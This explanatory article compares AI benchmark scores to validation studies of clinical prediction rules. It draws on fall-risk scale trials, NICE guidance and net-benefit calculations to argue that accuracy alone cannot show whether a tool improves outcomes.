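# Why benchmark accuracy fails to show whether a deployed AI system helps

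## What is the difference between an accurate tool and a helpful one?

A tool that makes predictions or answers questions is accurate if its outputs are right, and helpful if people end up better off because someone used it. Accurate tools are often helpful, but not always, and clinical epidemiologists, who study how well tests and treatments work across groups of patients, measure the two separately. The distinction also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers commonly describe these systems by their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers), but the people who buy or use them mostly want to know whether they will help.

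A hospital that scores each new patient's risk of falling can ask whether the score identifies the patients who will fall, and whether fewer patients fall because staff use it. It can answer the first question from ward records by comparing patients' scores with who later fell. To answer the second, it needs a comparison, such as similar wards that carry on without the score, because the records don't show how many patients would have fallen if staff hadn't used it. Researchers have run trials of fall-risk scales this way.

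### Measures of accuracy

In an invented example, 1,000 patients pass through the ward and 50 fall. The score flags 230 patients as high-risk, of whom 40 fall and 190 don't. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 760 of 950, which is also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 230, or about 17%. Roughly five flags in six are false alarms, despite 80% sensitivity and specificity, because most patients never fall.

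All three numbers depend on where the hospital sets the cut-off for "high-risk". A lower cut-off catches more of the patients who fall but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the tool ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should fall. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated tool would leave its AUC unchanged but make the predicted risks too low.

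Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) adapted a model of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery for a hospital in Utrecht, and describe it in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*. The model adds up weights for age, sex, smoking, earlier nausea or motion sickness, the type of operation, the type of anaesthetic and whether the patient goes home the same day, then converts the sum into a probability. The published weights give a risk of about 77% for a 40-year-old non-smoking woman who has been sick after surgery before and is staying in hospital for an abdominal operation under inhaled anaesthetic. They give a risk of about 7% for a 60-year-old male smoker with no such history who is having minor day surgery under an intravenous anaesthetic.

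The model had a modest AUC of 0.68, meaning that it ranked a patient who became sick above one who didn't about two times in three. Its calibration was much better, with a slope of 1.00, the ideal value, compared with 0.57 before the local update. A slope of 0.57 means the predicted risks were too spread out, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. Kappen and colleagues thought the updated model was good enough to try in practice, since rival models did no better and a well-calibrated model can still sort patients into risk groups.

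### From derivation to impact

Tools like this are called clinical prediction rules. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes three main stages in developing and evaluating one. The first is derivation, in which researchers take patients whose outcomes they already know and find the combination of facts that best predicts those outcomes.

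The next step is validation, which Mansmann and Ön (2025) define in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* as showing that the model also works well enough for patients who did not supply the original data. Internal validation stays within the same patient population and checks for overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its own data. External validation uses new patients from another place or time. Models can fail validation. Cowley and colleagues mention a rule for detecting serious bacterial infection in feverish children that did so much worse on new patients that it was useless for care.

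The third stage is impact analysis, which compares the decisions or patient outcomes of clinicians who use the rule with those of clinicians who give usual care.

Reilly and Evans (2006), in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*, tied these stages to what a clinician may conclude from them. Their hierarchy, in the version that Cowley and colleagues give, has five levels:

| Level | What researchers have shown | What a clinician may do |
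|---|---|---|
| 1. Derivation | Some set of facts predicts the outcome in the original data | Wait; the rule is not ready for patient care |
| 2. Narrow validation | The predictions hold up in one setting | Use the rule cautiously, for patients like the original ones |
| 3. Broad validation | The predictions hold up across varied settings, patients and clinicians | Rely on the predictions being accurate |
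| 4. Narrow impact analysis | Using the rule improves clinicians' decisions in one setting | Let the rule inform decisions, cautiously, in similar settings |
| 5. Broad impact analysis | Using the rule improves decisions across varied settings and patients | Use the rule in varied settings and expect care to benefit |

The important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. At Level 3, a clinician can believe a prediction of 30% but has no evidence yet that acting on it does any good. A tenth successful validation in a tenth country makes the accuracy more certain but leaves the rule at Level 3. Reilly and Evans write that without impact analysis, clinicians cannot know whether using a rule will help or harm.

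An AI benchmark corresponds to the validation stage. It tests a system on questions with known answers, ideally ones that were not in its training data, and the score is the share it gets right. A good result on one benchmark is roughly Level 2, and good results on many varied benchmarks are roughly Level 3. Even these ratings are often generous, because a validation study draws its patients from the kind of people the rule is for, whereas benchmark tasks may be rather different from the requests a system receives in use.

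### Benefit as a comparison

The benefit of a tool is a difference:

benefit = outcome with the tool − outcome under usual practice

In the invented ward example, similar wards without the score might have 50 falls per 1,000 patients. If the wards with the score also have 50, the benefit is zero, whether the sensitivity is 80% or 99%. If they have 42, and the wards really are alike, then using the score has prevented eight falls per 1,000 patients, even if its AUC is mediocre.

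Usual practice is a harder standard to beat than it may sound, because people without the tool are already making predictions. Nurses keep an eye on unsteady patients. When Kappen and colleagues tested the nausea model, the anaesthetists who never saw its output still gave more preventive drugs to the patients at higher risk. (Some of that may have come from talking to colleagues who did see it, or from knowing that they were in a study.)

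Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, collected 31 studies that compared rules with clinicians' judgement on the same patients. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the two missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. In the only two where the rules missed fewer, they also produced more false positives. A rule that only matches clinicians' judgement may be very accurate and still do little for patients, unless it saves time or tests.

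A benchmark measures neither the outcome of people's work with the tool nor the outcome without it, so it can't show the difference between them. The system answers by itself, nobody acts on its answers, and no comparison group does the same work without it. A ranking only compares systems with each other. A human baseline, where experts take the same test, comes closer, but it compares a system working alone with a person working alone, much as those 46 comparisons did. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system needs to compare people who have it with similar people who don't.

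Medicine has the same gap. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic...*, point out that the vast majority of studies of diagnostic rules measure accuracy against a reference test and don't compare the rules with existing care, yet people often judge the rules' usefulness from those studies. They also note that a rule can help without being more accurate, by changing the timing of care. One trial in their review tested a chest pain pathway that combined a risk score with an earlier repeat blood test. The pathway nearly doubled the odds that a patient went home within six hours and had no major cardiac event in the next 30 days, presumably in large part because it was faster.

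### Probabilities and recommendations

A prediction has no effect until someone acts on it. Reilly and Evans classify clinical prediction rules by how much of the decision they leave to that person. An assistive rule gives only a probability, on the assumption that accurate predictions lead to better decisions. A directive rule recommends an action based on the result, such as ordering an X-ray above a certain score. Directive rules leave less room for clinical judgement but are more likely to change what clinicians do, although clinicians can ignore either kind.

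The Utrecht group tested the nausea model in both forms. Kappen and colleagues first randomised 79 anaesthetists, who together treated over 12,000 patients in two years. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on a screen throughout the operation, with no advice on what to do about it, and the other worked as usual. The anaesthetists who saw the risks gave significantly more preventive drugs, but the incidence of nausea and vomiting did not fall.

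The researchers then brought the model back into the same department with a treatment recommendation next to each probability, and compared the periods before and after. Prescribing improved and fewer patients became sick. This design is weaker than the earlier trial's, because other things may have changed between the two periods. Of the 42 anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which alone might have raised prescribing. Kappen and colleagues still think the tool is the likely cause, since both prescribing and sickness changed in line with the predicted risk. If they are right, the model's accuracy can hardly explain why one study succeeded and the other failed, because both used the same model.

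It is less clear why the first version failed. The predictions may have been too weak, the extra drugs too few, or the drugs less effective than everyone thought, and the trial could not show which explanation was right. Interviews and a survey did show that the anaesthetists, who mostly decide by intuition, found that bare probabilities took effort to use.

The first trial also points to a weakness in the five levels. Levels 4 and 5 require evidence of better decisions, but a change in the intended direction can be mistaken for an improvement. If the researchers had measured only prescribing, the assistive version would have looked like a success.

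Cowley and colleagues also describe two measures that Reilly and Evans proposed for the gap between a rule and its use. "Safety" is the share of patients with the condition who received the appropriate intervention, and "efficiency" is the share of patients without the condition who were spared it. These equal the rule's sensitivity and specificity only if clinicians follow the rule exactly. On the invented ward, if nurses take precautions for a random half of the flagged patients and for nobody else, 20 of the 50 fallers get them. Safety is then 40%, although the score's sensitivity is still 80%. Safety can also exceed sensitivity, if nurses take precautions for the flagged patients and for some fallers whom the score missed. This is why Cowley and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of potential impact only.

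### How few rules reach an impact study

For *Impact analysis studies of clinical prediction rules relevant to primary care*, Wallace, Uijen and colleagues (2016) searched 30 journals from 1980 to 2013, along with some other sources, and found 1,111 studies of prediction rules. Only 18 of these, covering 14 rules, were controlled tests of the effect of using a rule. The criteria were fairly strict, since they excluded uncontrolled before-and-after studies and any study where the rule was part of a larger package. Even with looser criteria, such tests would have been a small share of the total unless hundreds more had qualified.

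Ten of the 18 studies found an improvement in their main outcome. The tools reduced imaging in five of the six studies on ankle, knee and neck injuries, but three of the four studies that brought cardiovascular risk scores into general practice found no effect on what doctors did or on patient measures such as blood lipids. The Canadian CT Head Rule, which guides the decision to order a brain scan after a minor head injury, had 100% sensitivity in validation studies, but introducing it did not reduce scanning. Doctors said they were uneasy with parts of the rule and afraid of missing a serious injury.

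To appraise the studies, Wallace and colleagues used a four-phase framework that Wallace and an expert panel had developed in 2011:

1. Exploratory phase: check that the rule is accurate and that validation studies support it.
2. Preparation: look for barriers to its use, find out whether clinicians will accept it, and run a pilot.
3. Experimental phase: test the rule against usual care while recording how often clinicians really use it.
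4. Long-term implementation: see whether a rule that worked stays in use.

Fifteen of the 18 studies met the first requirement by testing an externally validated rule. Only five had identified and dealt with barriers beforehand, and only six had assessed whether clinicians found the rule acceptable. Twelve tracked use of the rule, which ranged from 57.5% to 100%. How closely clinicians followed a rule was not clearly linked to whether it worked. Four of the ten successful studies followed up for another 5 to 12 months, and the effect lasted in all four.

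The odds that an untested rule helps can't be inferred from "10 of 18", because researchers tend to pick promising rules for this kind of study, and in six of the 18 they were testing a rule they had helped to develop. The outcomes were also mostly decisions rather than patient outcomes. The same is true of the 27 randomised trials that Sanders and colleagues reviewed in 2017, only three of which had a patient outcome as the main one. A rule can help patients, though. In one of those three trials, British patients whose doctors used a score for sore throat recovered in a median of four days, against five for patients under a policy of delayed antibiotics.

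Later counts are no more encouraging. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed up a random sample of 109 papers that each presented a new model between 1995 and 2020. Researchers had externally validated the models from 18 of the papers and assessed the impact of only one model. Yet when the team surveyed the original authors, 17 of the 34 who replied said that clinicians had used their model in practice. Four of those 17 models had been externally validated, and none had an impact study. Most of the models reportedly in use had therefore not got past Level 1 of the five levels.

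Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 papers developing such models by 2024. Medlock, Vivat and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, found 77 models, of which 35 had been externally validated and none had an impact evaluation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) covers 169 studies of AI models for kidney disease, and none reported a prospective study of clinical impact either.

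The untested models may still be useful, but running trials of them all is not feasible. Kappen and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, which is to calculate whether using a model could plausibly improve outcomes. The calculation combines the model's measured accuracy, the results of earlier trials of the treatment, and assumptions about how clinicians will respond. They would reserve the large comparative studies for models that pass.

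## Do fall-risk scales prevent falls?

Fall-risk scales probably don't prevent falls by themselves. Researchers have tested them more thoroughly than most prediction tools, in dozens of validation studies and several cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole wards, hospitals or care homes to use a tool or not. In the trials that come closest to isolating the effect of the score, people fell about as often without it as with it. These trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. If there is none, the scales, which are only moderately accurate, may not be accurate enough to be useful, or staff may have nothing useful to do with the scores.

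### What the scales score

A nurse usually completes a fall-risk scale from the patient's notes and a brief examination, adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. Three of the best-known scales are the Morse Fall Scale, STRATIFY (the St Thomas's Risk Assessment Tool in Falling Elderly Inpatients) and the Downton Index.

| Scale | What adds points | Range | Usual cut-off for high risk |
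|---|---|---|---|
| Morse Fall Scale | A recent fall, more than one diagnosis, a walking aid, an intravenous drip, a weak or impaired gait, forgetting one's own limits | 0–125 | 45 |
| STRATIFY | A fall before or since admission, agitation, poor eyesight, frequent trips to the toilet, difficulty moving from bed to chair and walking | 0–5 | 2 (sometimes 3) |
| Downton Index | Earlier falls, five types of drug, poor sight, poor hearing, impaired limbs, confusion, an unsafe gait | 0–11 | 3 |

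Ordinary patients can reach these cut-offs. On the Morse scale, a second diagnosis adds 15 points, a drip 20 and a weak gait 10, so a patient with all three scores 45 and counts as high-risk without ever having fallen. Each item on the Downton Index adds one point, so a care-home resident with poor eyesight who takes a diuretic and a separate blood pressure drug reaches the cut-off of three.

### How accurate the scales are

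*Instruments for assessing the risk of falls in acute hospitalized patients* (Aranda-Gallardo et al., 2013) pooled the results of prospective studies in acute hospitals. STRATIFY did best, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 67.5%. The Morse scale had 75.5% and 67.7%, and the Hendrich II model had about 63% and 64%.

Barker, Morello and colleagues (2016), in *6-PACK programme to decrease fall injuries in acute hospitals*, ran a trial on 24 Australian wards that hospitals had nominated because falls were common there. Even on these wards, patients fell during only about 29 of every 1,000 admissions. At its pooled accuracy, STRATIFY would flag roughly 340 of those 1,000 patients, of whom 23 would fall. Another 6 patients would fall without being flagged. A flagged patient would be nearly eight times as likely to fall as an unflagged one, but only about one flag in 15 would be correct,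 and nurses would have to take extra precautions for a third of their patients.

Pooled figures also hide a lot of variation. *Validation and reliability of Falls Risk for Hospitalized Older People (FRHOP)* gives sensitivities from 43% to 95% and specificities from 27% to 78% across fall-risk tools. Some of the variation comes from different cut-offs and some from different patients. When David Oliver and colleagues published STRATIFY in 1997, its specificity was 88% at the hospital where they developed it and 68% at a second hospital. *Identifying subtypes and determinants of fall risk perception in older adults* quotes a specificity of 83% for the Morse scale, about 15 percentage points above the pooled figure.

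Care homes are a harder setting because so many residents fall. Rosendahl and colleagues (2003) tested the Downton Index in Swedish residential care and found a sensitivity of 81% to 95%, depending on how long they followed the residents, but a specificity of only 35% to 40%. In a home where half the residents fall in a year, a scale like that would flag about three-quarters of all residents. *The use and predictive performance of the Peninsula Health Falls Risk Assessment*, a study of 25 Australian care homes, found that another widely used scale predicted falls poorly.

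A validated scale may therefore not be accurate enough. Its validation study may have had a disappointing result, or may come from a ward quite unlike the one where nurses now use the scale. Aranda-Gallardo and colleagues ranked STRATIFY first but would not recommend it, or any other scale, to a hospital that had not tested it locally. Ten years later, Cortés, Vásquez and Mendoza (2023), in *Validation of the stratify scale for the prediction of falls*, still described STRATIFY's accuracy as uncertain and ran another validation study, in Bogotá.

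### Why Oliver gave up on his own scale

Oliver, a geriatrician, had by then rejected STRATIFY himself. In *Falls risk-prediction tools for hospital inpatients. Time to put them to bed?*, Oliver (2008) wrote "I am happy to recant" and added that he did not think STRATIFY or any other tool was good enough for its purpose.

He objected to scores that sort patients into high and low risk. He accepted checklists of treatable risk factors, such as low blood pressure, poor eyesight or sedative use, because each item can prompt a specific action. He also thought that scores for hospital readmission and sudden deterioration worked well, partly because clinicians use them to estimate a probability.

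Oliver's first complaint was about the tools hospitals used. Many were home-made, or were validated scales to which staff had added items that looked relevant. The additions mixed up factors that predict falls with factors that cause falls or that staff can change. *Hospital Fall Prevention*, a 2013 review, found that of the 43 hospital programmes that assessed each patient's risk, 23 used a tool with no known measurement properties.

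Oliver did not think any tool, even a properly validated one, performed consistently well on all the measures that matter in practice. If most flags are false alarms, staff end up treating most of the ward as high-risk, so the score doesn't help them choose which patients to focus on. A scale that misses many fallers may lead staff to relax about patients who are in danger.

A scale also has to improve on what nurses already know. Oliver pointed to a study in which Vassallo and colleagues compared STRATIFY and the Downton Index with nurses' judgement for 200 patients on a rehabilitation ward. A single observation by the nurses, whether the patient tended to wander, predicted falls with better overall accuracy than either scale, but it missed more of the patients who fell.

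Another weakness was that hospitals tended to score patients only once, even though an older patient's risk can change within days as delirium or an infection comes and goes. Rescoring may not easily fix this. Aranda-Gallardo and colleagues found that when nurses repeated the Morse scale during the stay, it was worse at distinguishing patients who would fall from those who would not, though this finding rests on a single study.

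Oliver also argues that completing a form can make staff feel they have done something about falls when they have done nothing. A national survey of English and Welsh hospitals had found that scores often led to a small, standard set of actions that were unlikely to prevent many falls. Oliver adds that some of the better studies in which hospitals reduced falls had not used a prediction score.

Oliver says that a prominent researcher called this advice "unethical", saying it meant simply letting patients fall. He cites a paper by Janice Morse, who developed the Morse Fall Scale. Oliver replied that the trial evidence for fall prevention in hospitals was contested, and that many of the programmes with lasting results had addressed individual risk factors, trained staff and made wards safer. No randomised trial had yet tested a fall-risk scale on its own, so neither of them could settle the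 matter with one. Oliver was arguing from accuracy studies and his knowledge of wards.

### The Hamburg nursing-home trial

The first such trial appeared a year later and is still the most direct test of a validated scale. Meyer, Köpke and colleagues compared the Downton Index plus nurses' judgement with nurses' judgement alone in *Comparison of a fall risk assessment tool with nurses’ judgement alone* (2009). They had described the planned comparison in *Predicting the risk of falling* (2005).

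The researchers invited 78 nursing homes, drawn at random from registers for Hamburg and the surrounding area, and 58 took part. Each had at least 30 residents and either used no fall-risk tool or agreed to stop using one. The team randomly selected about 20 residents per home who were at least 70, could walk with or without help, and had lived there for more than three months, for a total of 1,125 residents.

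Nursing staff from every home first attended a 60-to-90-minute session on what causes falls and the best-supported ways to prevent them. Meyer and colleagues wanted usual care to be good and roughly equal everywhere, so that any later difference would come from the scale. They then randomly assigned 29 homes to complete the Downton Index every month and 29 to use no tool. Staff recorded each fall on a special form, and the researchers visited at least every two months to check the records.

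| Over 12 months | Index plus judgement (574 residents) | Judgement alone (551 residents) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who fell at least once | 299 (52%) | 291 (53%) |
| Falls | 1,016 | 1,014 |
| Fractures from falls | 42 | 40 |
| Hospital admissions after falls | 121 | 135 |
| Residents newly given hip protectors | 28 | 30 |
| Residents newly given walking aids | 43 | 46 |
| Residents newly given bedrails | 45 | 55 |

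None of the differences was statistically significant. The rows on hip protectors and walking aids suggest a reason. Nurses who had the scores did not hand out more of this equipment than nurses who didn't, so the scores had little chance of changing the outcome. (They could still have kept a closer eye on high scorers, which the table would not show.)

The index took about 475 hours of nursing time: about 22 for staff training, 143.5 for the first assessments and 310 for the monthly updates, which took three minutes each. That time cost about €10,500 in nurses' wages. Meyer and colleagues concluded that nurses should avoid fall-risk tools because the tools waste scarce time and have no clinical benefit.

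That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The share of residents who fell was an estimated 0.7 percentage points lower with the index, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10.3 points lower to 8.9 points higher. The trial had enough residents to detect a drop from 53% to 39%, which would be a very large effect for a form that takes three minutes. It could easily have missed a drop from 53% to 47%. Using the index takes about 50 minutes of nursing time per resident over the year, and many homes would gladly spend that to spare 6 residents in 100 from falling.

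Still, a hidden benefit of that size seems unlikely, given that the groups had nearly the same number of falls and the nurses' recorded precautions hardly differed. The trial's other weaknesses don't clearly favour either side. Nurses knew which group they were in, and they also recorded the falls. The training session had just reminded them what causes falls, so the scale may have added less than it would in an ordinary home. Meyer and colleagues expect the result to apply to other scales, since most rely on the same risk factors.

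### Trials that removed the score

Many hospitals already use a scale, so researchers can also test one by removing it. *Falls risk score removal does not impact inpatient falls* (Jellett, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that did this on 20 wards over ten months, with groups of wards dropping the score at different times. Staff stopped completing the short screening tool but still fully assessed each patient's risk factors and took the preventive measures that followed from the assessment, so the trial isolates the effect of the score quite well.

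Falls were 16% less frequent without the score (a rate ratio of 0.84). The 95% confidence interval, 0.67 to 1.05, runs from a third fewer falls to 5% more, so removing the score may have had no effect. The result is hard to reconcile with scoring preventing many falls, because removing it should then have caused a clear increase. The evidence on serious injuries is much weaker. Their rate ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.26 to 3.09, so the rate could have fallen by three-quarters or tripled. Staff reported saving 36 seconds of paperwork per patient.

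Morris, Haines and colleagues, in *Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)* (2021), followed ten Australian private hospitals for three months. Five hospitals continued scoring every adult patient from 0 to 10 on admission. The other five dropped the score but kept the list of possible precautions, from which clinicians chose using their own judgement. The hospitals without scores had 228 falls, or 3.11 per 1,000 bed days, and those with scores had 191, or 3.84 per 1,000.

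The trial was designed to show that dropping the score was not much worse than keeping it. An advisory group had decided that up to two extra falls per 1,000 bed days would be tolerable. That limit is generous, since the hospitals that kept scoring had fewer than four falls per 1,000 bed days, but the results also met a stricter limit of one extra fall.

Morris and colleagues suggest that dropping the score may even reduce falls. This depends on the analysis:

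| Analysis | Estimate without the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio, adjusted for each hospital's earlier fall rate | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| Rate ratio, unadjusted | 0.81 | 0.54 to 1.22 |
| Difference in falls per 1,000 bed days, adjusted | −0.59 | −1.61 to 0.42 |
| Difference in falls per 1,000 bed days, unadjusted | −0.84 | −2.25 to 0.57 |

Only the first interval excludes "no difference". Randomising only ten hospitals also left the groups rather unequal. Patients averaged about 61 years old in the five hospitals that dropped the score and about 68 in the five that kept it, counting each hospital equally. Younger patients fall less, and adjusting for earlier fall rates should partly correct for this, but the researchers could not adjust for age directly because they had no data on individual patients.

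Nobody had ever tested the measurement properties of the score that these hospitals removed, so the trial also can't show that hospitals would lose nothing by dropping a validated scale such as STRATIFY. The finding that dropping an unvalidated score did no harm is still useful to the many hospitals that have one.

### Programmes that included a scale

Fall-risk scores are usually part of a larger programme, so one could object that testing them alone is unfair. A score is meant to help staff direct precautions to the right patients, so it may prevent falls only if they also take those precautions.

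Barker and colleagues tested this kind of package on 12 wards and compared them with 12 that continued their usual care. Nurses on the test wards updated a nine-item risk tool for every patient on every shift. Each high-risk patient got a "falls alert" sign and at least one of five other measures: supervision in the bathroom, a walking aid within reach, a toileting schedule, a very low bed, or an alarm that sounded when the patient got up. An earlier non-randomised study of 271,095 patients at one hospital had linked the programme to fewer injuries.

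In the trial, staff followed the programme, using its components three times as often as staff on the control wards. Yet there were 7.46 falls per 1,000 bed days with the programme and 7.03 without it, a rate ratio of 1.04 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.37). The ratio for injuries was 0.96 (0.72 to 1.27).

In Hamburg, the score seems not to have changed what nurses did, but here nurses did much more and patients still fell, which suggests the precautions themselves were the problem. Barker and colleagues note that separate trials of low beds and bed alarms had also found no effect, and that the programme did nothing specific about delirium, although about half of hospital falls happen to confused patients. Nurses on the programme wards may have reported falls more diligently, which would hide some benefit, but the researchers saw no jump in reported falls when the programme began.

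A programme in the United States had a better result. Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Fall Prevention in Acute Care Hospitals*, randomised eight units in four hospitals, with about 10,000 patients over six months. Nurses on the programme units completed the Morse scale, and software matched precautions to the risk factors they recorded, then printed a bedside poster, a patient handout and a care plan. A patient with an unsteady gait would get different instructions from one who forgot to call for help. The adjusted rate was 3.15 falls per 1,000 patient days on the programme units and 4.18 on the others. Injuries did not differ significantly.

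The two trials' results are closer than they look, although tailoring may well explain the difference between them. The American trial found a reduction of about 25%, but in only eight units, and the interval for the Australian result includes reductions of up to 22%. Even if the tailored programme works, the American trial provides little evidence that the score is useful as a prediction, because the software used the individual items of the Morse scale much like a checklist of risk factors, which is the use that Oliver supported. *Supported implementation of tailored hospital fall prevention interventions* (2026), the protocol of the PROTECT trial, describes a new test of tailored prevention on 12 wards in Sydney.

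Some effective prevention may not need a risk score. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals* (2022), a meta-analysis led by Morris, covers 43 studies. Educating patients, staff or both was the only type of intervention with a significant pooled effect. It cut the rate of falls by about 30% (interval 4% to 49%). Education could also partly explain the Hamburg result. Staff in both groups had received it, so any benefit would have reached all 58 homes without creating a difference between the groups.

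### Would better predictions help?

The scales date from when nurses had to add up the points by hand. A hospital's electronic records now contain far more information about each patient, and a machine-learned model can update its predictions without using a nurse's time. If the main problem is that the scores are too inaccurate, such models should do better at preventing falls.

Even a large dataset contains few falls for a model to learn from, because they happen in fewer than 1% of hospital stays, according to *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026). Cho and colleagues nonetheless built models with an AUC of about 0.85 and put them to use in South Korean hospitals, which makes their work more informative than another validation study about whether predicting falls helps prevent them.

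*Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk in Inpatients* (2021) compares six units that received a model's predictions with six that kept using STRATIFY. The average fall rate fell from 1.92 to 1.79 in the units with the model and rose from 1.95 to 2.11 in the others. Most of the improvement came at once, with no continuing trend afterwards, and the rate of injuries did not clearly differ. Nurses with the model also took more precautions aimed at specific risks, so any benefit might have come from prompts to take those precautions rather than from more accurate predictions. A second study in 2023 extended the approach to more than one hospital. The two studies had mixed results, and neither assigned units at random, so other differences between the units could explain the gains.

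The improvement in accuracy is also smaller than it sounds. If risk scores follow bell curves of equal width among fallers and non-fallers, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a specificity of about 73% at a sensitivity of 80%, compared with STRATIFY's pooled specificity of 67.5%. On the Australian wards, this would cut the number of flagged patients from about 340 to about 280 per 1,000 admissions, and one flag in 12 would be correct instead of one in 15. Nurses would welcome the difference, but it would change their work little, and a better list of high-risk patients would not make bed alarms more effective.

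Alexander (2025) reports in *New AI fall prediction tool being rolled out across the NHS* that software from Cera Care predicts the risk of falling with 97% accuracy. It was already in use in more than two-thirds of England's regional health systems, and NHS England hoped it would prevent around 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often patients fall. If 1% of patients fall, a tool that never predicts a fall is right 99% of the time. Cera's clients receive care at home and probably fall much more often than that, so 97% could reflect real skill. But accuracy alone can't show how many falls the tool prevents.

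### NICE's advice against prediction tools

Less than two months after that announcement, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised health and care staff not to use prediction tools to estimate a person's risk of falling. This is the first recommendation in NICE's *Falls* (2025), and it applies in hospitals, care homes and people's own homes.

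The committee gave several reasons. The evidence on the tools was of very low quality, and their sensitivity and specificity were too low. Some were impractical in certain settings, since a patient with severe delirium can't do a timed walking test. Falls depend on the surroundings as well as the person, and the committee did not think anyone could predict them with any accuracy. It also called the tools a possible "distraction", because they sort people into high and low risk without any recommendation for what to do next. It noted that hospital staff did not use the results to decide on care.

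NICE's *Falls* (2024), a draft evidence review for the guideline, covers 34 cohort studies of 15 tools. The committee was looking for a sensitivity of about 70% and would accept a somewhat lower specificity. STRATIFY performed best in hospitals, and the committee thought it had potential but did not trust the evidence enough to recommend it. The pooled sensitivity of 80% that Aranda-Gallardo and colleagues found would have met the committee's target, so the decision not to recommend STRATIFY reflects doubts about the quality of the studies at least as much as the accuracy they reported.

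The draft review included only validation studies and reviews of them, so it excluded the trials by Meyer, Jellett and Morris, which are more direct evidence on whether anyone should use a scale. NICE's stated reasons for its advice are the scales' poor accuracy and the committee's knowledge of what staff do with scores. The trials independently support the same advice.

NICE recommends offering a comprehensive assessment instead of a risk score to everyone in hospital or residential care who is 65 or over, or who is 50 to 64 and has a condition that raises their risk of falling. Staff look for and address treatable problems, including low blood pressure on standing, delirium, poor eyesight, unsuitable footwear and risky medicines. This follows Oliver's distinction between scores and checklists, but the evidence for this approach in hospitals is not strong either. The committee found only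 limited evidence on medication reviews and exercise for inpatients, and only small, single studies of changes to the ward.

NICE found little usable evidence on wearable devices said to predict falls, because most of the studies took place in laboratories. Its first recommendation for research was to study how accurately these devices identify people at risk.

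## When does an accurate warning prevent harm?

An accurate warning prevents harm if someone acts differently because of it and the new action helps the person at risk. NICE has asked for accuracy studies of wearable devices, but these would not test either condition. Researchers can still estimate beforehand, with calculations short enough to do by hand, whether a score is accurate enough to be worth acting on and roughly how much harm it could prevent.

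A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 30 of whom would fall if their care did not change. Its score for predicting falls has 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Would fall | Would not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 291 | 315 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 679 | 685 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 315 flagged patients, 24 would fall, which gives a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Of the 685 unflagged patients, 6 would fall, or 0.9%. A flagged patient is therefore almost nine times as likely to fall as an unflagged one, although more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

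### Is the score accurate enough to act on?

That depends on what staff do about a flag. Moving a walking aid closer to the bed is probably worthwhile for a patient with a 2% risk of falling, whereas paying someone to sit with the patient all night is probably not worthwhile even at 7.6%. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit that takes this into account. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives it in this form:

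net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients, and p the risk at which one would act.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe p/(1 − p) as an exchange rate between false positives and true positives. Their main example is prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer will act at a risk of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. For this doctor, missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy cancels out a ninth of a cancer found. A doctor whose patient has young children and is very worried about cancer might act at a lower risk.

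Suppose staff in the invented hospital would take precautions for anyone with at least a 3% risk of falling. Each false positive then counts as 3/97 of a true positive, so the 291 false positives offset 9 true positives. This leaves 24 − 9 = 15 per 1,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.015. By this measure, the score is as valuable as one that found 15 future fallers per 1,000 patients and raised no false alarms.

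The hospital could also ignore the score and take precautions for everyone or for no one. Taking precautions for everyone would cover all 30 people who would otherwise fall, along with 970 who would not. Taking precautions for no one has a net benefit of zero by definition.

| Risk at which staff would act (p) | Use the score | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.5 | 25.1 | 0 |
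| 1% | 21.1 | 20.2 | 0 |
| 3% | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.7 | −21.1 | 0 |
| 10% | −8.3 | −77.8 | 0 |

(The figures are net true positives per 1,000 patients.)

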